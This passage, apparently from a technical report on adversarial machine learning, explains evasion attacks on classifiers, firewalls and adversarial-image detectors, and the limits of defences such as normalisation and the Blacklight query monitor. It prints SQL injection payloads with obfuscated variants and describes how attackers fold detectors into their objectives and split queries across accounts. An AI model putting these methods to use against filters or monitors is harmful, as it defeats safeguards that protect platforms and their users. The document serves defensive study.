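Attackers with full access to a model are still very successful. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (2026) reports an attack on a classifier that distinguishes AI-written from human text. Like HotFlip, the attack uses the gradient to rank token swaps. It changed 99.3% of the classifier's answers, but the resulting text no longer read naturally.

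### Invisible characters and look-alike letters

One kind of text attack does leave the text looking the same to a reader. A computer stores text as a series of numbered characters and then draws them on the screen, and different series can produce the same picture. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, describe four ways to exploit this:

- **Invisible characters**, such as the zero-width space, take up no room on the screen.
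- **Look-alike letters** come from other alphabets. The Cyrillic "а" looks like the Latin "a" but has a different number.
- **Reordering** uses control characters meant for mixing scripts such as Arabic and English. With them, the stored letters "dab" can appear as "bad".
- **Deletion** adds a letter followed by a backspace character, so the letter is stored but never shown.

A model processes the stored characters, so it may replace a character outside its vocabulary with a placeholder, or split a common word into unusual pieces. Boucher and colleagues searched for the most damaging places to put up to five such changes. Against IBM's classifier for toxic comments, the last three methods reduced performance by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect on the classifier, perhaps because the software that splits the text into tokens ignored them.

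In another test, a model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With five changes, the attackers got the answer they wanted up to 80.0% of the time. About a third of the attempts would have counted as successes without any change, because the attackers tried for all three answers on each pair, including the correct one. The success rate fell only to 79.6% when they could see the model's label but not its scores.

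Criminals used the idea before researchers studied it. According to *Fall of Giants* (2021), phishers in 2018 put zero-width characters in malicious web addresses to get past Microsoft's Office 365 filters.

These attacks are unusual because a simple program can detect many of them in the raw text, without running the classifier. A zero-width space inside an English word has almost no legitimate use, whereas "humorous" in a film review is a correctly spelled word. Boucher and colleagues offer an online tool that checks pasted text for such characters. A filter that reads decrypted requests could apply the same rule if it first decodes the text correctly.

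Normalisation removes the changes before the text reaches the model. It deletes invisible characters, carries out the backspaces, puts the letters in the order they appear on screen, and replaces look-alikes with the usual letters. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) found that simple normalisation was enough to undo look-alike and zero-width attacks on detectors of AI-written text.

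Look-alikes are the hardest to remove completely, because Unicode, the standard list of characters, is so large. Boucher and colleagues also tried turning the text into an image and reading it back with character-recognition software. In a translation test, this stopped all the invisible-character, reordering and deletion attacks and most of the look-alike ones, but it lowered the translation score on ordinary text by 6.2%.

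An overly broad rule would also damage legitimate text. Russian uses the Cyrillic "а", Persian uses a zero-width character inside words, and some emoji consist of several symbols joined by another zero-width character. A marketplace with sellers in many countries would therefore do better to flag suspicious combinations than to ban whole groups of characters. One such combination is a single Cyrillic letter in an otherwise Latin word.

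## One perturbed image sent through a firewall, a decrypting proxy and a web application firewall

A filter can catch a zero-width space because the character is out of place in an English word, but the bytes of a perturbed photograph are ordinary brightness values. A company that decrypts and reads every upload will find a valid request containing a valid picture. Whether the picture is an adversarial example depends on what it really shows and what a particular model computes from it, and the traffic contains neither. Network controls can still make some attacks slower and more expensive, but some of these controls now use classifiers, which attackers can also evade.

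### Two uploads, stage by stage

This example, including its pixel values and scores, is invented. A seller photographs a knife that an online marketplace bans and shrinks the picture to 224 by 224 pixels. The seller then makes a perturbed copy, changing each colour value by at most 8 levels, and uploads both pictures as uncompressed BMP files. Each file contains 150,528 bytes of colour values and an identical 54-byte header that gives the picture's dimensions.

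A packet usually holds up to 1,500 bytes, and addresses and other delivery details take up 40 of them. Each upload therefore fills about 104 packets.

| Stage | What it can read | Original | Perturbed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet filter | Addresses, ports, sizes, timing | Port 443, about 104 packets | Port 443, about 104 packets |
| TLS connection | Encrypted records | 10 records | 10 records with different ciphertext |
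| Decrypting proxy | The HTTP request | An image upload of 150,582 bytes | The same headers |
| Web application firewall | The request and the file | Valid, no rule matches | Valid, no rule matches |
| Marketplace's own code | Decoded pixel values | First pixel 120, 131, 97 | First pixel 128, 123, 105 |
| Model | Scores | 97% "knife" | 2% "knife" |

The packet filter lets both uploads through because both go to the usual port for encrypted web traffic. Anyone recording the connections would see different ciphertext for the two pictures, but the same would happen if the seller uploaded the same picture twice, because each connection uses new keys.

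After decryption, the marketplace can search the requests for signs of an attack. *WAF-A-MoLE* (Demetrio, Valenza and colleagues, 2020) describes web application firewalls as a family of intrusion detection systems that check HTTP requests. The most common kind compares each request with a list of rules written by developers or a user community. The two requests here differ only in their colour values, where 120 has become 128 and 131 has become 123, and a rule can't forbid a brightness of 128.

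Most sellers upload compressed pictures. A perturbation adds fine detail that compresses badly, so the perturbed file would probably differ slightly in size from the original. Ordinary camera noise has the same effect.

### Why reading the request doesn't reveal the attack

The marketplace can decrypt its own traffic with the proxy, so encryption is only the first obstacle to detecting the perturbed image.

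A web application firewall mainly looks for requests that would make software misbehave. The classic example is SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a form. Suppose a site checks a login by searching its database for a user with the given name and password, and someone enters the name `admin' OR 1=1#`. The quotation mark ends the name early, `1=1` makes the condition true for every user, and `#` turns the password check into a comment. A firewall can recognise this because database languages have a published grammar and customers' names don't contain "OR 1=1".

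A filter can run similar checks on a picture. For example, an attacker may put false dimensions in a file's header to crash the program that decodes it, so a filter can compare the header with the file's length. But the header of the perturbed knife picture is correct. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its work on web security, draws the same contrast with SQL injection in *Input threats*, part of its AI security guide. It describes adversarial inputs as "syntactically and semantically valid".

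Storing signatures of known adversarial examples doesn't work either, because an attacker can compute a new perturbation for each picture and model. If each pixel in the three-pixel cat can change by up to 8 levels in either direction, there are 17³, or 4,913, possible pictures, and the classifier labels 886 of them "dog". The list would need a signature for each of those 886. Another picture of a cat would need its own list, and for a real photograph the list would be far too long to store.

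The list would also be wrong for other models. Suppose a second company classifies the same three-pixel pictures with different weights:

h(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1.5

The second classifier gives the original picture, with pixels of 153, 204 and 51, a score of 0.3 and also labels it "cat". Changing the pixels to 145, 212 and 43 lowers the first classifier's score from 0.1 to −0.18. The second classifier's score stays at 0.3 because the effects of the three changes cancel out, and it labels all 4,913 pictures "cat". The bytes 145, 212 and 43 are therefore an adversarial example for one company's classifier but not for the other's.

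Real neural networks can differ in the same way. Nakkiran showed this with examples that fooled one network but almost never fooled another trained on the same task.

A filter that uses only the bytes gives the same verdict whichever classifier is behind it. The correct verdict differs between the two companies, so the filter must be wrong for one of them. The correct verdict also depends on the true class. If a photograph of a dog had produced the values 145, 212 and 43, "dog" would be the right answer and there would be no attack. A program that could always work out the true class from the pixels would be a better classifier than the one it protects, so the marketplace should use it instead.

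A firewall can usefully block an attack even if it harms only some targets. A site that handles names safely can receive the SQL injection `admin' OR 1=1#` without any damage, but firewalls can block it everywhere with few false alarms because honest customers almost never type it. Small perturbations share no such recognizable pattern, so a filter that knows nothing about the model would have to miss most of them or block many legitimate photographs.

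The argument is therefore weaker when an attack adds something that normal inputs rarely contain, such as invisible characters. According to OWASP, searching for unusual inputs is often ineffective against evasion because attackers design adversarial examples to resemble normal inputs. It makes a partial exception for adversarial patches, which may be unusual enough to detect.

If the marketplace decoded each picture at the proxy and ran a copy of its classifier there, the copy would also give the perturbed knife 2%. To detect the perturbation, the proxy could compare that score with a different model's score or with the classifier's score for a smoothed version of the picture. It could also run a network trained to recognise adversarial images.

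These checks are model-layer controls even if the marketplace installs them on the same machine as its firewall, because they process decoded pixels and depend on a model's computation. Running a second model on every upload can take as much computing power as running the first, and the engineers may have to retune the check whenever they change the classifier. An attacker who knows about the check can include it in the search for a perturbation, as attackers have done with defences that clean the picture first.

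### What network controls do achieve

TLS stops other people from perturbing a seller's picture on its way to the marketplace. Without it, whoever runs the Wi-Fi in a café could alter an honest seller's photograph so that the model classifies a garden chair as a weapon. TLS does not protect against a seller who perturbs the picture before the phone encrypts it.

Requiring an account reduces the number of people who can attack a model and helps the service trace an upload to a person. But attackers may use stolen accounts or create several.

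Limiting requests slows an attacker who searches for an adversarial image by querying the service. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 requests takes about 167 hours, or a week, at one request per minute. With ten accounts it would take less than 17 hours, unless the service also limits the total. According to NIST's guide to attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), recent search methods typically need fewer than 1,000 requests, which one account could send in less than 17 hours at the same rate.

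OWASP puts the number of requests needed for an adversarial patch attack in the tens. A transfer attack needs no requests before it sends the finished example, so a rate limit has no effect on it. Strict limits are also not possible for some services, such as those that help dispatch ambulances or must analyse all of a company's traffic.

A long search can be noticeable without decryption. Ten thousand uploads of the knife would total 1.5 gigabytes and about a million packets, all from one account and perhaps one address. But a dealer listing a warehouse full of goods could produce similar traffic, so volume alone is weak evidence. Query monitoring is more specific because it compares the decoded pictures with each other.

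A gateway can also remove scores from the model's replies, which would have stopped the leak in Proofpoint's email headers. OWASP warns that attackers can still estimate the scores by sending slightly different inputs and watching when the label changes. It compares removing scores to hiding a model's gradients, which has a poor record as a defence on its own.

Filters can block known files by their cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's bytes that is identical for every exact copy. If sellers share a perturbed picture that gets past the model, the marketplace can add its hash to a blocklist. But changing a single colour value by one level gives the file a new hash, which isn't on the list.

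A small change to a picture changes its perceptual hash only a little, so the marketplace could use the hash to match the perturbed picture to a known photograph of the same knife. It would then block the picture without deciding whether it was adversarial. The marketplace would have to decode the picture and already have a similar one on its list of known photographs, so a new photograph of a different knife would get through. Attackers can also design perturbations to change a perceptual hash.

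| Control | What it stops or slows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| TLS | Changes made in transit | Changes made before upload |
| Accounts | Anonymous attacks | Stolen or multiple accounts |
| Rate limits | Long searches through the service | Transferred examples |
| Hidden scores | Searches that need precise scores | Searches that use only labels |
| Cryptographic hashes | Exact copies of known files | Any altered file |

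### When the filter is itself a classifier

Rules for web application firewalls are hard to write because the same attack can take many forms, so some companies, including Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, have added machine learning to their firewalls. These firewalls learn from examples of harmless and malicious requests, so an attacker can alter a malicious request to make the firewall misclassify it as harmless.

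Demetrio and colleagues built a tool to do this with SQL injections. It starts with a request that the firewall correctly blocks and makes random changes that a database ignores. For example, it can turn `admin' OR 1=1#` into:

- `ADmIn' oR 1=1#`, with different capitals
- `admin'/**/OR 1=1#`, with an empty comment in place of a space
- `admin' OR 0x1=1#`, with one number in hexadecimal
- `admin' OR 1 LIKE 1#`, with a different comparison

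The tool gets a score from the firewall's classifier for each new version and sorts the versions from least to most suspicious. It then changes the least suspicious one again and keeps the result only if the change lowers the score. The search stops when a score falls below the blocking threshold. The tool keeps older versions so that it can return to one of them when it gets stuck.

TextFooler searches in much the same way, but its synonyms often change the meaning of a sentence. Database languages have exact synonyms, so the altered request does the same damage as the original. Its true class is still "malicious", which makes it an adversarial example by the strict definition.

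The tool got past every learned firewall the group tried. One was a neural network that predicted each character of a request from the previous five and treated correct predictions as a sign of an attack. Others counted pieces of the request or built a graph of how the pieces were connected. In training, the classifiers' average accuracy ranged from 54.2%, which is close to chance if the two classes are equally common, to 99.85%. Evading the weakest classifiers shows little about the tool, but it also evaded those that were highly accurate on ordinary requests.

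These were research prototypes and open-source projects. The group trained classifiers on requests it had generated, because none of the developers it contacted would share their data. The tool also needs the classifier's score, but a commercial firewall normally reveals only whether it blocked a request, which would make the search slower.

Palo Alto Networks has reported similar attacks on traffic filters that use machine learning. According to Vassilev and colleagues, one attack evaded a deep-learning detector for the messages malware exchanges with the people controlling it. Another evaded a detector for the domain names that networks of infected computers generate automatically. Researchers carried out both as demonstrations, and neither led to a real attack.

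Other studies probably exaggerate how easy these filters are to evade. A network intrusion detector usually classifies a summary of each connection, such as its duration, protocol, service and number of bytes. An attack designed for images changes these values freely, but many combinations are impossible. A fast gradient sign step of 0.1 might turn a TCP connection into one that is 0.9 TCP, 0.1 UDP and 0.1 ICMP, although every connection uses exactly one of these protocols. The classifier may misclassify that summary, but no attacker can send a connection that matches it.

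In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Grini, Taheri and colleagues measured how often attacks produce invalid connection records. They trained a small neural network on NSL-KDD, a standard collection of these records, and ran seven well-known attacks on the malicious ones. They rounded yes-or-no values back to 0 or 1, then discarded any example that used more than one protocol or paired a protocol with an incompatible service or status. Up to 80.3% of the examples were invalid. Restricting the attacks to valid inputs made most of them 52.49% to 99.84% less severe.

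PGD and the fast gradient sign method suited this task badly because they change every value. The most practical attack, which Papernot and colleagues had used to test defensive distillation, changes only a few values. The Carlini–Wagner attack produced the fewest invalid examples. When Grini and colleagues used a convolutional network, a more complex design common in image recognition, PGD and three other attacks produced no valid examples.

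The 80.3% is the maximum over the seven attacks. It may still be too low, because the published filter doesn't check whether the remaining numbers are consistent with each other, such as whether the number of bytes is possible for the number of packets. The data is also dated, since NSL-KDD is based on traffic that researchers simulated in the late 1990s.

More importantly, the finding concerns attacks that ignore the rules of network traffic. An attacker can build those rules into the search, as Demetrio and colleagues did, so that every example is valid. Vassilev and colleagues describe FENCE, a framework that uses gradients to attack traffic classifiers while respecting the rules, and another method that learns the rules from data. The 80.3% figure is therefore a good reason to distrust high success rates from image attacks, but it is weak evidence that the filters can be trusted.

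### Where official frameworks place evasion

The main security frameworks classify evasion as a security problem, but most of the controls they list apply to the model. Vassilev and colleagues class it as an integrity violation, in which an attacker makes a system give wrong results. They name three defences that have held up and could work, all of which apply to the model rather than the traffic that reaches it: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which uses computer-checked proofs to bound a network's output. They cite research that found detecting adversarial examples to be as difficult as building a defence. They also expect that companies will need to combine these methods with ordinary software security.

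MITRE, a US nonprofit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems based on its older catalogue for computer networks. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces ATLAS entries, lists "Evade AI Model" as a way to avoid defences, gain access to a system or cause damage. The entry covers attacks on machine-learning malware detectors and network scanners as well as on image models. One of the mitigations is to detect adversarial inputs, which for photographs again requires a model.

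In *Risks*, part of Google's AI security framework, SAIF, the entry on model evasion recommends only one control, adversarial training and testing. Google Cloud (2025) lists that control under "Model Controls", separately from "Application Controls" such as managing access. Recommending only this control seems too little, because one of Google's own examples of evasion is look-alike letters, and the simplest remedy is to normalise the text before the model receives it. Google recommends input validation for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a model's input, but not for evasion. It also recommends access controls to prevent attackers from copying a model through its answers, which can be the first step of a transfer attack.

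OWASP's guide has the most useful division of controls because it assigns each one to a type of specialist. Information security staff handle monitoring, rate limits and access control, while AI engineers detect adversarial inputs, hide scores and make the model robust. This roughly separates controls that can work without interpreting the picture from those that depend on the model.

None of these frameworks contains the full argument that a filter can't recognise an adversarial example from its bytes alone. That argument follows from the definition of an adversarial example, and OWASP gives only part of it. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, comes close to the conclusion in *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), which lists adversarial inputs among the threats that get past conventional security controls. According to the paper, traditional monitoring covers network traffic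 and system calls, but AI systems also need monitoring of prompts, response times and unusual patterns of use.

This is practitioners' opinion, and the paper reports no experiment to support it. It also can't be counted as fully independent of Google's view, because Google contributes to the coalition. In September 2025, the Coalition for Secure AI (2025) announced that Google had donated SAIF data for a map of AI risks that traditional software security often misses.

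European law also treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity matter. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or law enforcement, but probably not the marketplace's photo filter. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* lists adversarial examples among the cyber-attacks that providers must take measures to prevent, and deals with ordinary errors and faults separately. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers usually use "robustness" for both. An engineer and a lawyer may therefore mean different things by the word.

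The difference could lead a company to give the whole task to its network security team, but the law requires more than that. The text reproduced by activeMind.legal requires measures against "AI specific vulnerabilities" and says that, where appropriate, they must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use adversarial examples. It doesn't prescribe a method. Good firewalls and strict rate limits would help a provider control such attacks, but the provider would still need a way to deal with a single transferred example.

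Providers now have more time to find one than the law originally allowed. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but Pala (2026) reported in June that the EU had delayed them (*EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI under Annex I, which covers regulated products (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*).

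## Ten detectors that were meant to recognise adversarial images

A service that can't make its classifier robust might still try to recognise adversarial examples and refuse them. A detector checks a single decoded picture, often along with the classifier's internal values, for signs that someone has perturbed it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers and got adversarial examples past every one. This may be so hard to fix because, by a later theorem, a detector that withstands every perturbation of a given size can in principle be turned into a classifier that withstands perturbations half as large. Detectors do catch attackers who don't know about them, but on a busy service they may raise thousands of false alarms for each attack they catch.

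### What the detectors looked for

Three of the ten detectors used a classifier trained to recognise adversarial images. One group added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a network that recognises ten digits. A second group trained a separate network to tell clean pictures from altered ones, and a third attached a small network to the classifier's inner layers.

Three more used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a collection of pictures varies most. Their designers hoped that perturbations would show up in the directions in which natural pictures hardly vary. Two compared distributions, either of whole batches of pictures or of the network's internal values. The last two blurred the picture or switched off random parts of the network to see whether the answer changed.

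Carlini and Wagner considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows its type and how the defender trained it, and can train a similar one. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's weights. In every case they built on their own earlier attack, which searches for the smallest L2 perturbation that causes a misclassification.

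In the table, an arrow shows how the average L2 size of a successful perturbation changed when the attacker also had to evade the detector.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | 2.05 → 2.26 on MNIST |
| Separate network | Caught 98% on MNIST | 2.05 → 2.31 on MNIST |
| Network attached to inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 → 0.227 on CIFAR-10 |
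| Minor components of the picture | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded by leaving those components alone |
| Classifier limited to the main components | Not tested separately | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Components of inner layers | First stage caught 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | No special attack needed |
| Comparison of whole batches | Missed batches of 100 on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | No special attack needed |
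| Density of internal values | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | 2.05 → 3.81 on MNIST |
| Random switching-off (dropout) | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 2.05 → 3.68 on MNIST, about 5 times larger on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring | Undid 80% on MNIST | No increase |

Some of the detectors' early success came from testing them against weak attacks. The detector attached to the inner layers caught 99% of examples made with the fast gradient sign method or another simple attack, but it did far worse against a stronger attack that wasn't designed to evade it.

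One detector worked on MNIST only because of the black borders around the digits. The pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are almost always pure black, so the minor components of these images consist mostly of the border. Ordinary attacks brighten the border slightly, and the detector detected that change. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, so the difference between clean and adversarial images disappeared. The density detector also failed on CIFAR-10, where the adversarial image looked more typical of its class than the original did 80% of the time.

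### Adding the detector to the attacker's objective

An attacker who knows about a detector can treat it as one more thing to fool. For the density detector, Carlini and Wagner searched for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · ( f(x + δ) + d(x + δ) )

The penalty f falls as the classifier gets closer to choosing the wrong label, as in the original attack. The new penalty d is zero when the picture looks normal enough to the detector and grows as it looks more suspicious.

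Suppose a detector protects the three-pixel cat classifier by flagging any picture whose second pixel is more than 60 levels brighter than its first. In the original, the difference is 51 levels. The attack that moves every pixel by 8 levels raises it to 67, so the detector catches it. But the attacker can instead brighten the second pixel by 1 level and darken the other two by 8. The difference is then exactly 60, which the detector allows. This reduces the attacker's margin, because g is now −0.1 instead of −0.18, but the label is still "dog".

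When the detector is itself a network, Carlini and Wagner merge it with the classifier. They give the combined model an extra class, "adversarial", with the score

(D + 1) × the highest ordinary score

where D is positive if the detector flags the picture. If the ordinary scores are 12, 8 and 4 and D is 0.5, the extra class scores 18 and wins. If D is −0.5, it scores 6 and the usual winner stands. The attacker can now run the original attack on the combined model and ask for any ordinary wrong class. This worked every time against the separate network.

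The dropout detector held up best overall. Dropout switches off random units of a network, normally only during training. The detector keeps it on afterwards, runs the picture through the network about 30 times, and flags it if the outputs vary too much. The merged model failed here, with the detector still catching 60% of the examples, because the measure of variation uses probabilities instead of scores and again no single value of c suited the search. Carlini and Wagner instead fixed several random versions of the network and looked for one perturbation that made them all confidently give the same wrong answer, which would leave no variation to detect. That attack succeeded 98% of the time.

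Fooling the dropout detector took noticeably larger perturbations. On MNIST they were almost visible, and fooling the density detector took slightly larger ones. On CIFAR-10 the average size was 1.1, or about 5 brightness levels per value, which Carlini and Wagner still judged imperceptible. They considered dropout the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

Keeping a detector's weights secret gave little extra protection. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half, trained a network with an "adversarial" class on each half, and attacked one network using only the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with an average perturbation of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same procedure against networks without the defence.

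### Turning a detector into a classifier

Ten broken detectors don't prove that the eleventh will fail. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a more general reason for doubt. Call a detector robust on a picture at distance ε if it accepts the original with the correct label and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or labels it correctly. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 and never rejects anything:

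1. Run the detector on the picture. If it accepts the picture, return its label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search every picture within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and return that label.
3. If there is no such picture, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust to changes of 8 levels, and an attacker has changed each value in a photograph by at most 4 levels. The original is within 4 levels of the altered picture and the detector accepts it, so the search will find at least one accepted picture. Even if it finds a different picture from the original, that picture is within 4 levels of the altered one and therefore within 8 of the original. The detector correctly labels everything it accepts in that range, so the classifier returns the right label.

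Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. If a sender repeats each bit three times, a receiver can detect up to two errors, because 000 needs three errors to become 111. The receiver can correct only one error, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is closer to what it received.

The argument's weakness is the search in step 2. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and each can take nine values within 4 levels of the original, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ pictures to check. Nobody knows a shortcut that is guaranteed to work for a neural network. The theorem therefore shows that anyone who claims to have a robust detector is also claiming that a robust but very slow classifier exists. It doesn't provide a usable classifier or show that robust detection is impossible.

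Tramèr thinks that should make the claim less believable, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images and still do much worse on new ones. The construction needs no extra training data, and it uses its enormous computation only when classifying. Nobody has found a way to use that kind of computation to make a classifier robust, but this is evidence only about current methods, and someone may still find one.

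Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied that a slow classifier could be far more robust than any that existed. One detector's figures implied 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against L2 perturbations of up to 2.9. By the theorem, a classifier could then reach 75% at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the designers had tried only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Adaptive tests could also give badly wrong results. One group that used them claimed robustness on MNIST at a distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest picture of a different digit.

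The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it rejects any picture that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. Results with mathematical proofs fit this pattern closely. A CIFAR-10 classifier reached a provable 39% at 4/255, and a detector reached a provable 37% at 8/255. With current methods, letting a model reject pictures seems to roughly double the perturbation it can withstand. None of this covers adversarial patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't behave like a distance.

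### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

High detection rates are still common. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) reports almost perfect accuracy across several attacks. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector for vision-language models that represents the model's internal values as a few active features out of 32,768. It flags a picture that activates too many of the 256 features most associated with attacks. With the threshold set to flag 2% of clean pictures, the version that combined three layers caught 97% of adversarial ones on average. With features chosen using an older attack, the detector still caught 90% to 99% of M-Attack's pictures, depending on the dataset.

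Those tests used only attacks that ignored the detector. Their results are encouraging for a service whose attackers download a standard tool and don't suspect that a detector is in use, but they don't show how long the protection would last once attackers adapt.

The detector in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) comes closer to something a company could install beside a web filter. It measures fine changes in brightness across a picture and needs no access to the classifier. The paper reports that an adaptive attacker can push this measure close to its normal value, but only by accepting a lower success rate or a larger perturbation.

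Other recent work does include adaptive attacks. *USAD* (2026) adds the detector's statistic to the attacker's objective. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, compare a picture with 70 general phrases and check how the pattern of matches changes when they shift or blur the picture slightly. They score the detector by how often it rates a random adversarial picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%. On CIFAR-10, the score fell from about 99% to an average of 79% when the attacks also targeted the detector.

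Their *GraphRectify* (2026), which adapts an existing detector to a new classifier, scored 87.7% against attacks aimed at both models. Those attacks always gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and fooling the detector. An attacker could try other weights, and the dropout experiment showed how much a better objective can matter.

In November 2026 the same two researchers published *Learning to Verify*, which describes a detector that relies on a form of adversarial training. A second network learns to give the true label to pictures that fool the classifier, including pictures made to fool both networks. The detector flags a picture when the second network gives the classifier's answer a low probability. On CIFAR-10, it caught 38.8% of adaptive L∞ attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 21.5% at 1%. Four simpler detectors, similar to older designs, let through 97% to 100% of attacks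 aimed at them.

This fits Tramèr's theorem well. The best of these detectors is largely a robust classifier used as a detector, and it has the same weaknesses. The second network was correct on 85.7% of clean pictures, compared with 93.4% for the ordinary one. It was also trained only on L∞ perturbations, and an L2 attack got past it 95.6% of the time. That attack's limit was 3.0, six times the usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10, so the figure probably overstates the problem.

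### A thousand false alarms for each attack

Suppose one upload in 100,000 is an attack, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean pictures. Out of 100,000 uploads, it flags about 1,000 clean ones and at most one attack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's newest detector, with its 21.5% detection rate, would raise about 4,600 false alarms for every attack caught. Allowing it to flag 5% of clean pictures would catch more attacks, but would also raise the number of false alarms per attack caught to about 12,900.

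Laboratory tests hide the problem because they usually contain a far higher proportion of attacks. In the sparse-autoencoder tests, half of the pictures were adversarial, and 97.7% of the pictures that the combined version flagged on familiar data were attacks. If one picture in 100,000 were an attack, only about one in 2,000 of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for half of its alarms to be real. Checking such a rate takes hundreds of thousands of clean pictures. The sparse-autoencoder tests used 100 per dataset, and *Learning to Verify* used 2,000. Carlini and Wagner recommended in 2017 that researchers report detection at a 1% false-positive rate. This makes detectors easier to compare, but a 1% rate is far too high for this marketplace.

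A detector raises fewer false alarms per attack when attacks are more common. With one attack in every 100 uploads, a 1% false-positive rate means only about one false alarm per attack. What happens after an alarm also matters. Blocking 10,000 honest sellers for every million uploads would be unacceptable, and reviewing their pictures at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours. The marketplace could limit the check to new accounts or to categories in which sellers often try to hide banned goods. A detector could still be useful there even if most of its alarms were false, because a reviewer who opens a flagged photograph will see the knife regardless of the classifier's score.

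## Blacklight and the monitoring of repeated queries

An attacker who searches for an adversarial example by querying a service usually sends it hundreds or thousands of nearly identical pictures, which honest users rarely do. The service can therefore detect the search by looking for similar queries, without deciding whether any single picture is adversarial. A defence that doesn't change the model has its best chance against this kind of attack. A monitor called Blacklight stopped every search in its designers' main tests. Other researchers later got past it by making their queries less alike, and it can't catch an adversarial example that the attacker completed elsewhere.

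### How Blacklight compares pictures

Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed this kind of monitor in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Their monitor kept a separate history for each account and banned any account whose queries were too similar, so an attacker with several accounts could switch to another. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack of 328 queries in which the monitor detected only six. The attacker changed accounts after each detection and got answers to the other 322.

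Blacklight compares each new picture with all the pictures the service has recently received, whoever sent them. Comparing the pixels directly would be far too slow. When Li and colleagues tried it, comparing one ImageNet picture with a million others took 23 minutes. Blacklight instead reduces each picture to a short fingerprint:

1. Add a secret random number to each pixel value, wrapping round at 255, and sort the results into bins 50 levels wide. If the secret number for a pixel is 37, the values 120 and 123 become 157 and 160, which fall into the same bin.
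2. Slide a window of 20 values along the picture, one value at a time. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 windows. For ImageNet, the window is 50 values long.
3. Compute a cryptographic hash of each window. If even one value in the window has moved to another bin, the hash is completely different.
4. Sort the hashes numerically and keep the top 50 as the fingerprint.

Blacklight flags a picture if more than 25 of the 50 hashes in its fingerprint match those of any stored picture. Identical pictures always have the same fingerprint, but an attacker who doesn't know the secret numbers can't predict which windows it will include.

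Suppose an attacker changes every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by one level. Each value has about a 2% chance of moving to another bin, so about 62% of the windows stay the same and roughly 30 of the 50 hashes match. If every value changes by 8 levels, fewer than 2% of the windows stay the same. A finished adversarial example may not match the original at all, so Blacklight relies on the attacker sending many similar pictures while creating it.

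The fingerprints of a million pictures take up about 2 gigabytes. Checking a CIFAR-10 picture against them takes 4 to 8 milliseconds on a desktop processor, compared with 50 milliseconds for the classifier. A longer history of queries doesn't slow the check, but the service still has to clear the history periodically, for example once a day.

### Eight attacks, none successful

Li and colleagues ran eight search attacks on four image classifiers, allowing each run up to 100,000 queries. Blacklight detected every run before the attack succeeded. When the service refused the flagged queries, none of the attacks succeeded. The table shows four of the attacks on ImageNet. NES estimates the gradient from random changes to the picture, and SurFree searches along different directions near the decision boundary.

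| Attack | Success without Blacklight | Average queries without Blacklight | Queries before first detection | Share of queries detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, using scores | 99% | 11,201 | 2 | 99.4% |
| Boundary Attack | 74% | 67,356 | 42 | 95.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 99% | 12,402 | 7 | 98.7% |
| SurFree | 100% | 8,783 | 7 | 97.6% |

The last column matters most against a persistent attacker, because the attacker learns something about the model from every answered query. Refusing individual queries also does less harm than banning accounts when the monitor makes a mistake.

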